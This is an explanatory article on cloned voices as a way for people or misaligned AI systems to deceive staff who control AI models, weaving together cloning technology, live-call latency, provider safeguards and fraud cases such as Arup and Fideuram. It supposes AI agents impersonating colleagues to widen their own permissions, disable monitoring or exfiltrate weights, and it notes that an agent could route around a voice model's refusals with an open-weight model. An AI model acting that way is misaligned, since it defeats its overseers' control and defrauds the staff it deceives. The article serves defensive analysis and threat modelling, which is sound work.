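# Voice cloning as a channel for AI systems to manipulate their operators

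## Voice as proof of identity in organisations that run AI systems

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. Text-to-speech software produces it from text, while voice conversion software changes one speaker's speech to sound like another's. The term "voice cloning" probably comes from medicine. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, traces it to Yamagishi and collaborators, who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. King, a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh, describes decades of steady improvement and then one real break, when synthetic speech became natural enough that listeners may take it for a human being. This makes it usable for misleading both people and automated systems.

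Organisations have long treated a familiar voice as evidence of who is speaking, often without deciding to. Criminals exploit this habit through voice phishing, deceiving someone by telephone or voice message into giving up money, information or access. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reported research by the firm Gartner in which 41% of chief information security officers had encountered AI deepfake attacks in the past year. Gartner's warning covers video as well as voice, and the figure does not measure how many attacks succeeded.

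Companies that build and run AI systems have accounts departments, so they face the same payment fraud as other companies. They also employ people who can copy a model, change what it is allowed to do or switch it off. A caller who impersonates the right colleague could try to get one of these things done, and in principle that caller could be an AI system.

### Three ways an organisation relies on a voice

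Recognising a familiar voice is the least deliberate way of using voice as proof of identity. Somebody picks up the phone, knows the voice and carries on with the conversation. *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (Astranova and Issa, 2024) describes a test of this that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, ran in late 2023. A client had asked Mandiant to attack it under controlled conditions, and a member of the client's security team had agreed to let the testers imitate their voice. After several calls went to voicemail, a security administrator answered, "Hey boss, what's up?" The caller blamed a fault in the company's remote-access software, which was believable because the supplier had just had an outage. The administrator then clicked past two security warnings and ran the testers' file.

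Astranova and Issa attribute the call's success to the administrator's trust in the voice. That trust surely contributed, but the testers had also faked the number they were calling from, and the administrator greeted "boss" on answering, so the number on the screen may have helped too. This was one successful call, with no comparison call in an ordinary voice. It shows that the method can work on a security professional, but not how much the cloned voice added.

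An organisation can also use speech to confirm written messages. This practice developed as a defence against emails in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and asks for a payment. In December 2020, the FBI's page *Business Email Compromise* advised people to verify payment requests in person if possible, or by calling the person. Nacha (2019), the body that governs the main US network for bank-to-bank payments, passed on similar advice from an FBI agent, who recommended walking into the chief executive's office or speaking to them on the phone rather than relying on email alone. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* more specifically advises employees to place the call themselves, using a number they already know and never one from the message.

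That extra condition matters a great deal once voices can be copied. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) covers an indictment that US prosecutors announced in November 2026 against three people over a scheme to steal about $129 million. According to the indictment, the defendants emailed accounting staff in the chief executive's name and asked for help with a confidential transaction. They then arranged a phone or video call in which AI imitated the executive's voice, and sometimes the face. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated, for wire transfer instructions. No court has tried these allegations. If they are true, an employee who wanted to hear the boss's voice before paying heard an imitation of it. Such a call would satisfy the advice to speak to the chief executive on the phone,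 but it would fail Wells Fargo's test because the people who sent the email also set up the call.

The remaining use is speaker verification, in which software compares a caller's voice with a stored sample and decides whether the speaker is who they claim to be. Lloyds Banking Group introduced such a system for telephone banking in 2018. Customers enrolled by saying "my voice is my password", and the software checked later calls against more than 100 characteristics, including accent and speed of talking, according to Biometric Update's *Lloyds Banking Group deploys Nuance voice biometrics*. Within five years, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds account with an AI copy of his voice made from five minutes of recorded speech. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* also reports that several American and European banks used voice authentication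 at the time.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) state that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used" to verify identity. They allow some other biometrics, meaning automatic recognition from bodily or behavioural traits, but only alongside a physical device that the user holds. Part of NIST's reasoning applies to biometrics in general. These traits are not secret, since other people can often obtain them online without consent. The usual accuracy figure also leaves out deliberate imitation. NIST requires permitted systems to accept an impostor no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but the impostor in that test does not try to imitate anyone.

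Automatic voice checks can also reject the right person. In a complaint decided by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a customer of the bank first direct had failed its Voice ID check, and the call handler offered to transfer him to somebody else for verification. So even an organisation with speaker verification depends on how its staff handle callers who fail it. For the people who run AI systems, the two human uses of voice are probably more important, since Astranova and Issa observe that companies seldom rely on automatic voice checks.

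### Operators and what they can do

An operator is a person with authority over an AI system or the machines it runs on. A researcher who can start a training run is an operator, and so is a help-desk worker who can reset that researcher's password. Some operators work for other companies. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its technology partner, Microsoft. That policy was restrictive, but it still gave some authority to Microsoft's staff.

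A deceived operator could misuse five powers:

- Access to model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold most of its value. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost. They need only the model's basic design, which the weights themselves may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND then put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). They can also run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring.
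- Credentials and permissions. An operator can reset a password, issue an access key or give an account wider rights, including an account that an AI system uses.
- Deployment, which is the decision to release a model to customers or to put it to work inside the company, and on what.
- Monitoring settings. Logs, alerts and filters let people see what a system is doing, and somebody has the right to change them.
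- Shutdown. An operator could stop a system that ought to keep running, or, on a false assurance, leave one running that ought to stop.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) similarly suggests that an AI system might try to get staff to widen its access privileges, share sensitive information or, at worst, copy weights to an outside server. In one scenario, an AI system pressures researchers who hesitate to disable monitoring.

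Attacks on these people need not be expensive. Researchers interviewed 32 experts for RAND's 2024 study and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights. They included social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, among the ways of compromising existing credentials. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to the know-how behind AI models, with 20 experts at a workshop in May 2025. Those experts judged social engineering feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with a few days and a budget of up to $1,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to defenders' human and process failures, which leave attackers little need for technical skill.

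These ratings are expert estimates of feasibility, and nobody measured a success rate. Social engineering also covers far more than cloned voices. RAND's original scoring assumed an average technology company with ordinary defences, and a leading AI developer may well be better defended. Still, the ratings make it hard to assume that only a foreign intelligence service would try.

### Who is behind the call

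The same cloned voice can reach an operator in three quite different situations. Evidence about one of them often doesn't carry over to another.

*A person uses a clone.* A human chooses the victim, writes the story and conducts the call, and the software supplies the voice. The $129 million fraud indictment describes this arrangement, including a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", as do reports of the theft of over HK$200 million from the engineering firm Arup. The Mandiant test also fits this pattern, but it was done with consent and was not a crime.

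*A person directs an AI agent that makes the call.* The person sets the goal, and the agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, does the listening and answering. It combines speech recognition, a language model that composes replies, and text-to-speech that voices them. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) cites earlier work in which such a combination processed speech faster than people speak it, and concludes that fully AI-driven voice agents are already feasible. The "cloning" in its title refers to learning from recordings how a good call-centre agent handles a conversation. A criminal would want an agent that can do this and also pass as a particular person, which is a separate task.

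Experiments are more relevant to this situation than known crimes are. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in voice phishing, cites Sanket Badhe's work on agents that simulate scam calls and another project on automating voice phishing. Automation most obviously changes how much human labour such scams need. The defendants in the $129 million case allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, with a person impersonating the lawyer.

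*An AI system deceives its own operators without anyone telling it to.* The system pursues an aim that its developers and users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and tries to get an employee to act in its favour. Dassanayake and colleagues call any such attempt a manipulation attack. They divide manipulation into incentives, persuasion and deception. A cloned voice would count as deception because the operator acts on a false belief about who is speaking.

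The evidence for this possibility is indirect. Researchers have tested how persuasive models are and how they behave in simulated conflicts with their developers. But in July 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues wrote that scenarios in which a model manipulates people to reach a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight or obtaining its weights, "have not yet been tested". Fraud cases show what employees will do for a convincing caller, which is relevant whoever the caller is, but they don't show whether an AI system would ever choose to make such a call.

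Borderline cases depend on whether a person wanted the deception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an adversary might poison a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets when triggered. The leak would come through the company's own AI system, but a human attacker would still be directing it. By contrast, if an agent with a legitimate task decided on its own to impersonate a manager to get past an obstacle, nobody would have instructed it to deceive anyone.

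An AI system's position inside a company matters as well as its motive. Mandiant's testers had to gather names, job titles and phone numbers from public sources before they could pick a target. An AI system working inside a company may already have access to the staff directory and project history. It may also have access to recorded meetings, which Astranova and Issa identify as material for voice clones when an intruder finds them on a company machine. The system may even help run the chat or email service that an employee would use to check a suspicious call.

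### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation establishes whether that person may have the request carried out. People easily confuse the two on the telephone. In Mandiant's account, the administrator took the caller's voice for the boss's and treated that as sufficient reason to override warnings from the web browser and Windows, although whether a manager may waive such warnings by phone is a separate question.

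Even perfect authentication would not establish whether a person is authorised to do what they are doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an employee with legitimate access who passes secrets to an outsider is acting without authorisation, even though every identity check was correct. The experts RAND consulted for the 2024 study generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

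In a voice-cloning attack, the employee misidentifies the caller by ear, and the company's computers then correctly authenticate the employee by password or security key. The logs therefore look much like those left by a dishonest insider. They show a real member of staff using their own account, perhaps for something they do every week.

Stronger login technology therefore offers only limited protection. NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it prevents an impostor's website from capturing usable credentials, without relying on the user's vigilance. Such a method helps against a caller who wants a password, but not against one who asks the operator to log in as usual and change a setting. NIST also describes "authentication intent", which requires the user to take an explicit step, such as pressing a button on a security key, so that malicious software can't use the key unnoticed.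 The button press is good evidence that the operator meant to log in, but it doesn't show whether the operator had the right to make the change that followed or had been lied to about the reason for it.

The distinction between identity and permission applies to AI systems as well as to people. A company may correctly identify an internal agent by its account every time it makes a request, but the agent may still have no right to widen its own permissions or turn off its own monitoring. An operator who has that right can approve the change without knowing that the agent asked for it, because the request came in a voice that sounded like a colleague's.

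## How a voice is cloned and used in a live call

A cloning system needs something to say and a recording of the person who should seem to say it. The recording can be very short because developers have already trained the system on a huge amount of other people's speech, about 50,000 hours for VALL-E, a Microsoft research model that King uses as a case study. The recording only steers the system towards one of the many voices it can already produce.

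### From a recording to a new sentence

The traditional way to represent a voice is a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording. The network often comes from speaker verification and was trained to tell a very large number of people apart, so two recordings of the same person should give similar lists. Researchers usually compare lists $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

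The network that produces an embedding learns from short clips, so it relies on cues from the physical shape of the speaker's vocal tract and mostly misses accent and personal habits of rhythm. King concludes that one embedding cannot rebuild a person's voice by itself. It is enough to steer a model that can already generate that speaker or a similar one.

Next, an acoustic model determines how the new sentence should sound. The text alone doesn't settle this. In King's example, "I like apples", a speaker might stress any of the three words. Earlier models learned an average of all the possible readings, which nobody would say, so their speech sounded flat or muffled. Current models pick one plausible reading at random, which makes their speech much more natural but less predictable. They sometimes skip or repeat words, run on past the end of the text or change accent mid-sentence. In a live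 call, unlike a recorded message, the caller can't discard a bad take before the listener hears it.

In many systems, the acoustic model produces a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has in each frequency band from moment to moment. A second network, the neural vocoder, turns the chart into a waveform, typically at 24,000 samples per second. In the newest systems, the cloning model instead generates a series of codes in the format an audio codec uses to compress sound, and the codec's decoder turns them into a waveform.

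Audio codes let developers treat speech much like text. A language model writes by predicting each piece of text from everything before it, and a speech language model does the same with codes. Given a few seconds of someone's speech and the text of a new sentence, it generates the sentence in that person's voice. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning because the recording is part of the input and the model itself does not change. In text-to-speech research, this method has largely replaced separate speaker embeddings. However, the sequences are long. Five seconds of speech may take 250 to 400 time steps, with 8 to 12 codes per step in a typical codec. A model that generated every code in turn would produce 2,000 to 4,800 of them, which is one reason developers are designing codecs with fewer steps.

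### Starting from speech instead of text

Voice conversion begins with a person talking, so the words, timing and emphasis already exist. An encoder, in effect a speech recogniser, extracts what the person is saying, and a decoder recreates it in the target's voice. Transcribing the speech into written text would remove most of the original speaker's identity, but a single wrong word could change the meaning. Most converters therefore use an intermediate form, often the probability of each speech sound at each moment, which retains slightly more of the original speaker's identity than text would.

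Voice converters usually copy the timing of the original speech and shift its pitch into the target's range. A live converter can do little else because it has to convert each sentence before the speaker finishes it. A fraudster impersonating an executive therefore gets the executive's timbre but has to imitate their manner of speaking. Most published systems are not designed to handle a difference in accent between the two.

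A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a separate text stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one in which a single neural network handles text, images and sound. The model therefore generates the voice itself as part of its output, which caused problems during testing.

A person running the conversation needs only a voice converter, or text-to-speech and fast typing. An AI agent needs either speech recognition, a language model and text-to-speech working in sequence, or a speech-to-speech model.

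### The delay budget

A voicemail can take as long to make as its maker likes. In a live call, an automated caller has to notice that the other person has finished, recognise the words, begin a reply and begin to speak it. The pause that the listener hears is roughly:

pause = end-of-turn detection + recognition + start of reply + start of speech + network delay

The listener waits only for the start of the reply, because the software can prepare the rest while the first words are playing. This works as long as the software generates speech faster than it plays. Engineers measure this by the real-time factor, which is the processing time divided by the length of the audio. A system that takes two seconds to generate four seconds of speech has a factor of 0.5, and one with a factor above 1 will eventually leave gaps.

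End-of-turn detection is difficult because a short silence may mean that the speaker has finished or is looking for a word. Waiting longer avoids interruptions but lengthens the pause before every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that listen and respond continuously instead of relying on a fixed wait. They can follow pauses and interruptions, and decide from moment to moment whether to speak.

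Published figures give a rough estimate of the delay before a cloned voice replies, although they come from different systems. GPT-4o responded to audio in 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average, which OpenAI compared to human response time in conversation. The response time runs from the end of the user's speech to the start of the model's, in one of OpenAI's own voices. For converting that speech to a cloned voice, it is reasonable to add 71 milliseconds, the delay its developers claim for StreamVC, which King regards as the state of the art in live voice conversion. The average pause is then 320 + 71 = 391 milliseconds, plus any delay from the telephone network. The 71 milliseconds count once per reply because a converter delays the whole stream of speech, not each word separately.

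Models that reason before answering take longer to respond. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the model's response time at 0.96 seconds with the least reasoning and 2.98 seconds at the high setting.

| System producing the reply | Reply begins | Allowance for cloned voice | Total before network delay |
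|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average | 320 ms | 71 ms | 391 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 960 ms | 71 ms | 1,031 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 2,980 ms | 71 ms | 3,051 ms |

Faster responses are lower in quality. The Gemini model scored 95.9% on a test of spoken reasoning at the high setting and 70.5% at the minimal one. GPT-Live instead hands difficult work to OpenAI's other models so that the model that speaks can stay fast.

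An operator can't rely on an unnatural pause to detect a cloned voice. A pause of 400 milliseconds would probably go unnoticed on the phone. Three seconds would seem slow, but the caller could cover the delay with a common phrase such as "let me just look that up." The live converters King describes add only 24 to 71 milliseconds to a human fraudster's own reaction time.

### How much speech a clone needs, and how good it is

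The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice has fallen steeply. Commercial systems of the late 1990s joined pieces of recorded speech and needed a few tens of hours from one speaker. Joseph Cox used five minutes of speech in his test of Lloyds. Research systems now commonly need about three seconds.

Three seconds of speech is enough to clone a voice, but a longer sample generally produces a better clone. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 openly available cloning models on 14,370 items from 204 speakers. Its measures included speaker similarity, how far the sound spectrum departed from the reference, and how many words came out wrong. Quality improved quickly as the sample grew from a few seconds to roughly 8–12, then levelled off. Some of the stronger models, such as CosyVoice and Higgs, kept improving with longer samples, while others, including StyleTTS2,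 gained little similarity.

Ten seconds of speech is about as long as a short podcast answer or a long voicemail greeting. Few people who give talks or attend recorded meetings could keep attackers from getting a sample that long, so a defence that depends on doing so is unlikely to work.

In the same tests, all the models made more word errors in long passages, and oddly formatted text confused most of them. Background noise in the sample had little effect on word accuracy for about half of the models, but other people talking over the target made every model's clones worse. Jin and colleagues also gave the models scripts from real robocalls, with delivery cues. The models matched the intended emotion less well than with ordinary sentences, and the results varied more between models. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the delivery, so a frightened employee might judge it differently.

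Some of these failures matter less in a conversation than in a benchmark. Phone calls consist mostly of short turns, so long passages are less of a problem. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, telephone audio distorted the clones more than any other form of compression. But the tests compared each clone with its own uncompressed version, so the result does not mean that a clone is easier to notice on the phone. A phone line also distorts real voices, and people are used to hearing colleagues that way.

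Software usually scores speaker similarity by comparing embeddings, which mostly miss accent and rhythm. King doubts that these scores predict what human listeners think. Listening tests also have problems. The developers of VALL-E 2 claimed to have reached human parity, but they relied on ratings from many separate listening tests. King considers this invalid because listeners judge each sample partly against the others in the same test.

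King is also sceptical about demonstrations that use celebrity voices, since the celebrity's speech was very likely in the training data. A fair test here would use the voice of a system administrator whose speech was not in that data. King found that the original VALL-E could not reproduce an unfamiliar speaker's Scottish accent, despite its developers' claims about what it could pick up from a sample. That assessment dates from spring 2025, with only minor edits since, and newer models may well do better.

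### When GPT-4o copied its user

A speech-to-speech model can clone a voice without being asked to. During testing in 2024, GPT-4o occasionally began speaking in the user's voice. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes a case in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI called such instances rare and unintentional.

This probably happens because a model of this kind learns to continue audio, and a recorded conversation contains at least two voices. Predicting what comes next doesn't identify any of those voices as the model's own, so its developers have to teach it that separately.

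OpenAI limited GPT-4o to preset voices that it had made with actors. In the later stages of training, it used speech in those voices as examples of correct answers. It also added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, this classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation from the preset voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that it was cutting off more non-English conversations than necessary.

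GPT-4o copied a voice without being told to, so the episode is relevant to whether an AI system might act without instruction. But it is weak evidence for deliberate deception, because the model copied the person it was talking to, who could hardly be fooled by their own voice, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing an aim. The episode is more useful as evidence that a model can learn to copy voices from general training on speech, even if nobody builds a cloning feature.

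Later documents cover the problem in less detail. For GPT-Live, released in July 2026, testers tried impersonation with the system-level checks switched off. OpenAI reports that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default", and it concentrated on other risks such as self-harm and emotional reliance. It published scores for eight categories of harmful content, but none for unauthorised voices, and did not mention spontaneous imitation of the user. The newer models may have improved, but outsiders can't tell by how much without figures.

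Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, published in August 2026, lists unstable voices among the known limitations of its live translation model. The voice may shift after a long pause, change gender, or stick to one speaker when several people talk in quick succession. Google DeepMind presents this as a quality flaw, and it does not involve imitating a chosen person. Still, it means keeping a speech model to the right voice was not a fully solved problem two years after GPT-4o.

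### Safeguards at the source

OpenAI's voice check works because the list of permitted voices is short, and the classifier only has to decide whether the speech matches the selected preset. A service that lets customers add voices needs a rule based on whether the voice's owner agreed, since a voice outside the preset list may be legitimate. For example, Google's developer guide *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* describes "voice replication" in the Gemini 3.8 speech models, alongside preset and custom-designed voices.

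A consent check can be as weak as a box that the customer ticks, which doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. Asking the speaker to record a statement of consent is stronger if the provider can tell a live speaker from a synthetic one. Providers can also refuse to clone particular people's voices, but this protects politicians and film stars much better than it protects the security administrator of an AI company, whose voice no provider would recognise.

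Other filters check what the voice says. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that classifiers monitor sessions on OpenAI's Realtime API, which other companies use to build voice applications, and can halt conversations that break OpenAI's rules on harmful content. GPT-Live has similar checks and can interrupt a reply or end the call. These measures are sensible against threats and abuse, but a caller who asks the help desk to reset a password says nothing overtly harmful. To stop that call, a filter would need to detect that the caller is not who they claim to be.

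Watermarking adds a signal to synthetic audio that software can later detect, but it does not prevent a call. Google DeepMind says it marks all output from its audio models with its watermark, SynthID. This could help investigators who have a recording and access to the right detector. It helps someone answering the phone much less, unless the phone system checks the audio during the call and the watermark survives transmission. A missing watermark proves very little, because the speech may come from a person or from another company's model.

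Speakers can add faint noise to their recordings before publishing them, so that cloning models produce a poor copy. Jin and colleagues tested tools that do this and found that SafeSpeech and a variant called SPEC worked best against most of the models. When the researchers ran SPEC-protected recordings through ordinary noise-removal software, the clones were generally still worse than those made from clean speech. These tools don't protect recordings that are already public.

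Providers' safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company checks for consent, compares the output with a list of voices or ends the session. Even if the developer's code included a watermarking step, the person running it could leave that step out. All 18 models in RVCBench's main comparison are openly available. Meta withheld its Voicebox model because of the risk of misuse, but King pointed out that there are plenty of open alternatives and estimated that the computing needed to train a new model costs a few thousand dollars.

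The same limitation applies to an AI agent inside a company. OpenAI says that the GPT-Live models cannot execute code and have little access to tools except through the models they delegate to. A research agent that can install and run software may not have these limits. Its own speech model might refuse to imitate anyone, but that would not affect a second, open-weight model that the agent ran as a tool. For such an agent, the company's controls on what it can install and whether it can place calls matter more than the safeguards in any one voice model.

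## Company frauds that used cloned voices

Criminals impersonated executives by phone long before they could copy a voice. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* reports that Israeli authorities accused a group of calling European companies, posing as senior executives and ordering transfers to their own accounts. Companies lost an estimated $1.8 billion to this "fake-CEO scam" over two years. The US Department of Justice later charged a man with taking over $1 million between May 2021 and February 2023 by impersonating senior leaders of a private equity firm and an investment firm.

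Cloned voices add to a fraud that already worked without them, so the size of a loss doesn't show how much the voice contributed. To judge that, it helps to know what the victim believed before hearing the voice and who else could have stopped the payment.

### Arup, January 2024

Arup is a London-based engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 employees. In January 2024, someone posing as the firm's UK-based chief financial officer wrote to a finance employee in its Hong Kong office, asking for a secret transaction. CNN, reporting on a police briefing that February, said the employee suspected a phishing email. He put his doubts aside after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent about HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 15 transfers.

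A senior police officer told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the victim was an imitation. According to HKFP, a Hong Kong news site, the criminals found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used it to imitate them. They recorded the fake videos in advance, and the imitated colleagues never had a conversation with the victim, so the delays of live voice conversion didn't matter. An employee in a meeting with senior managers may expect mostly to listen, which would make a recording easier to pass off as a live meeting.

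Arup is one of the best-known deepfake frauds, but it doesn't show that a cloned voice alone would have persuaded the employee. On the video call that changed his mind, he also saw familiar faces, and several colleagues seemed to be taking part in the confidential business.

The Arup employee discovered the fraud by checking with the firm's head office in Britain. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that a week passed between the first contact and the start of the company's own inquiry. Checking before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. Other people at Arup or its banks could also have queried any of the 15 transfers as unusual, though the published accounts don't explain what approvals the firm required.

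This case is better documented than most. Hong Kong police described the fraud within a week of receiving the report on January 29. An Arup spokesperson confirmed to Prakash that the criminals used fake voices and images, and said nobody had compromised the firm's internal systems. The construction magazine ENR reported in *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* that Arup would not confirm the sum, so the figure comes from the police. The press did not name the firm until May. The police had made no arrests when they announced the case, and these reports mention no recovered money.

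### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, and manages about €450 billion. Its chairman, Paolo Molesini, was a much more senior victim than the one at Arup. In February 2026, he received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The sender asked for urgent help with a foreign deal important to Intesa and said that, for technical reasons, the transfers had to go through Fideuram's treasury.

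A caller who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, the head of the law firm A&O Shearman's Italian practice, then confirmed the request. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which draws on the original report in the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The real Nastasi was not involved. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then gave details of the companies and foreign accounts that would receive the money.

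None of these accounts describes a call in Messina's voice. The criminals cloned the voice of someone outside the bank who could back up the message sent in the chief executive's name. They messaged Molesini as his boss, called him as a lawyer he knew and emailed him as the lawyer's firm, which must have looked to him like three separate confirmations.

Molesini told the finance department to pay, and the finance director carried out the order. The instruction really did come from the chairman, so nobody had to deceive the finance director, and a check on who was asking would have found nothing wrong. Only Molesini appears to have judged whether the deal was real, and a second person adds little protection if they simply defer to the first.

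Fideuram's internal controls detected the transfers only after the money had left. The bank alerted other banks and authorities abroad, and one bank in China blocked and returned more than €40 million. Milan prosecutors, working with magistrates in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered its seizure. The criminals had already converted much of the rest into cryptocurrency.

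Reuters (2026), in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, reported that €95 million left the bank, about €53 million came back and about €36 million is still missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. The gap may come from rounding, since "more than €40 million" in China plus €13 million in Portugal gives at least €53 million. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the recovery at €59 million, which closes the gap exactly, but someone may have calculated that figure by subtracting 36 from 95. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives a loss of €39.5 million and dates the fraud to February 23–25. By all these figures, the bank recovered more than half of the money but lost tens of millions of euros.

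That recovery depended on banks being able to block the money as it moved through other accounts. But if an operator sends a copy of a model's weights to an outside server, nobody along the route can return it, and deleting one copy doesn't rule out others.

Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and both Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The court seizure and criminal investigation support the account of the theft, but the claim that AI produced the lawyer's voice comes from people whose evidence the public can't examine. Prosecutors are investigating one foreign suspect, whose identity may be false, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). Molesini, who is not under investigation, resigned in March for what the bank called personal reasons. The public learned of the fraud only in late September, seven months after it happened.

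Milan prosecutors are investigating two other bank frauds that allegedly used cloned voices. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million of payments in May 2026. Investigators recovered part of the money in Barcelona after it had passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million and recovered some of it in Croatia. As of September, il Giornale reported no link between the three investigations.

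### The New York indictment, 2024 to 2026

US prosecutors describe a similar method on a larger scale in an indictment they unsealed on November 5, 2026. It covers the $129 million scheme described earlier, in which a fake chief executive referred employees to a fake lawyer, and dates it to between July 2024 and February 2026. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) adds that the group sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign before arranging the call.

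A close voice match probably mattered most for the chief executive, whom the employee might have heard before. The lawyer was more likely to be a stranger, and a stranger only has to sound like a lawyer. One defendant allegedly played most of the British lawyers himself from his handwritten script. Prosecutors allege that the group also used AI to imitate lawyers, but this part of the fraud could have worked without it.

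Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys*, reports that the fake lawyer's script was also meant to convince victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. A lawyer can plausibly ask for this because confidentiality is a normal part of legal work.

In October 2024, an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message from the supposed chief executive about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee contacted a supposed lawyer and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, which the firm's operations department stopped at the last moment. Edelson doesn't explain what made the department suspicious, or whether the employee heard a cloned voice. The fraud deceived the employee and failed only because the payment also had to go through other staff.

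ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the alleged losses of six victims:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, UK | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

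The six listed losses add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the $129 million total, and average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid (129 / 5.3). The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, and if there were only 2,000, roughly one in 80 paid. This estimate is crude because the six listed victims may not be typical. "Targeted" may also often mean a single email that nobody answered, so little can be inferred about how often the call itself worked. Still, the estimate suggests that a method that nearly always fails can bring in a lot of money.

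The charges are allegations. Police in Spain and Britain arrested the three men between June and September 2026, and US extradition requests were pending in November. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), refers to AI as "super intelligence", but the conduct it describes requires only people with tools for imitating voices and faces.

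### Smaller losses and failed attempts

The first widely reported case was at a British energy firm in March 2019. Its chief executive took a call from someone who sounded like the head of the German parent company and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The Wall Street Journal published the story that August, based on an account from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his boss's voice. The caller rang again to say that the parent company had repaid the money, then a third time to ask for another payment. The executive refused because the repayment still had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number. The first payment had already been transferred from Hungary to Mexico.

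In this case the criminals made the request itself by voice, which was rare in the later frauds. But the evidence is thin. The insurer did not name its client. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, believed that the criminals had used commercial software, and he found the result realistic when he tried one such product on his own voice. His test showed that cloning was possible in 2019, but not that the criminals had done it.

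In early 2025, scammers imitated Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to approach some of the country's richest business people. The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) names the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Prada's Patrizio Bertelli among the targets. According to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*, Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account. He believed he was helping to ransom journalists held in the Middle East, but the journalists did not exist. Investigators traced and froze the money, and il Giornale reports that he got almost all of it back.

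Three companies have described attempts that failed:

- LastPass, which makes a password manager, published its own account in April 2024. An employee received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail in an imitation of the chief executive's voice. The employee ignored them because colleagues didn't normally do business on WhatsApp and the messages were suspiciously urgent, and then told the security team.
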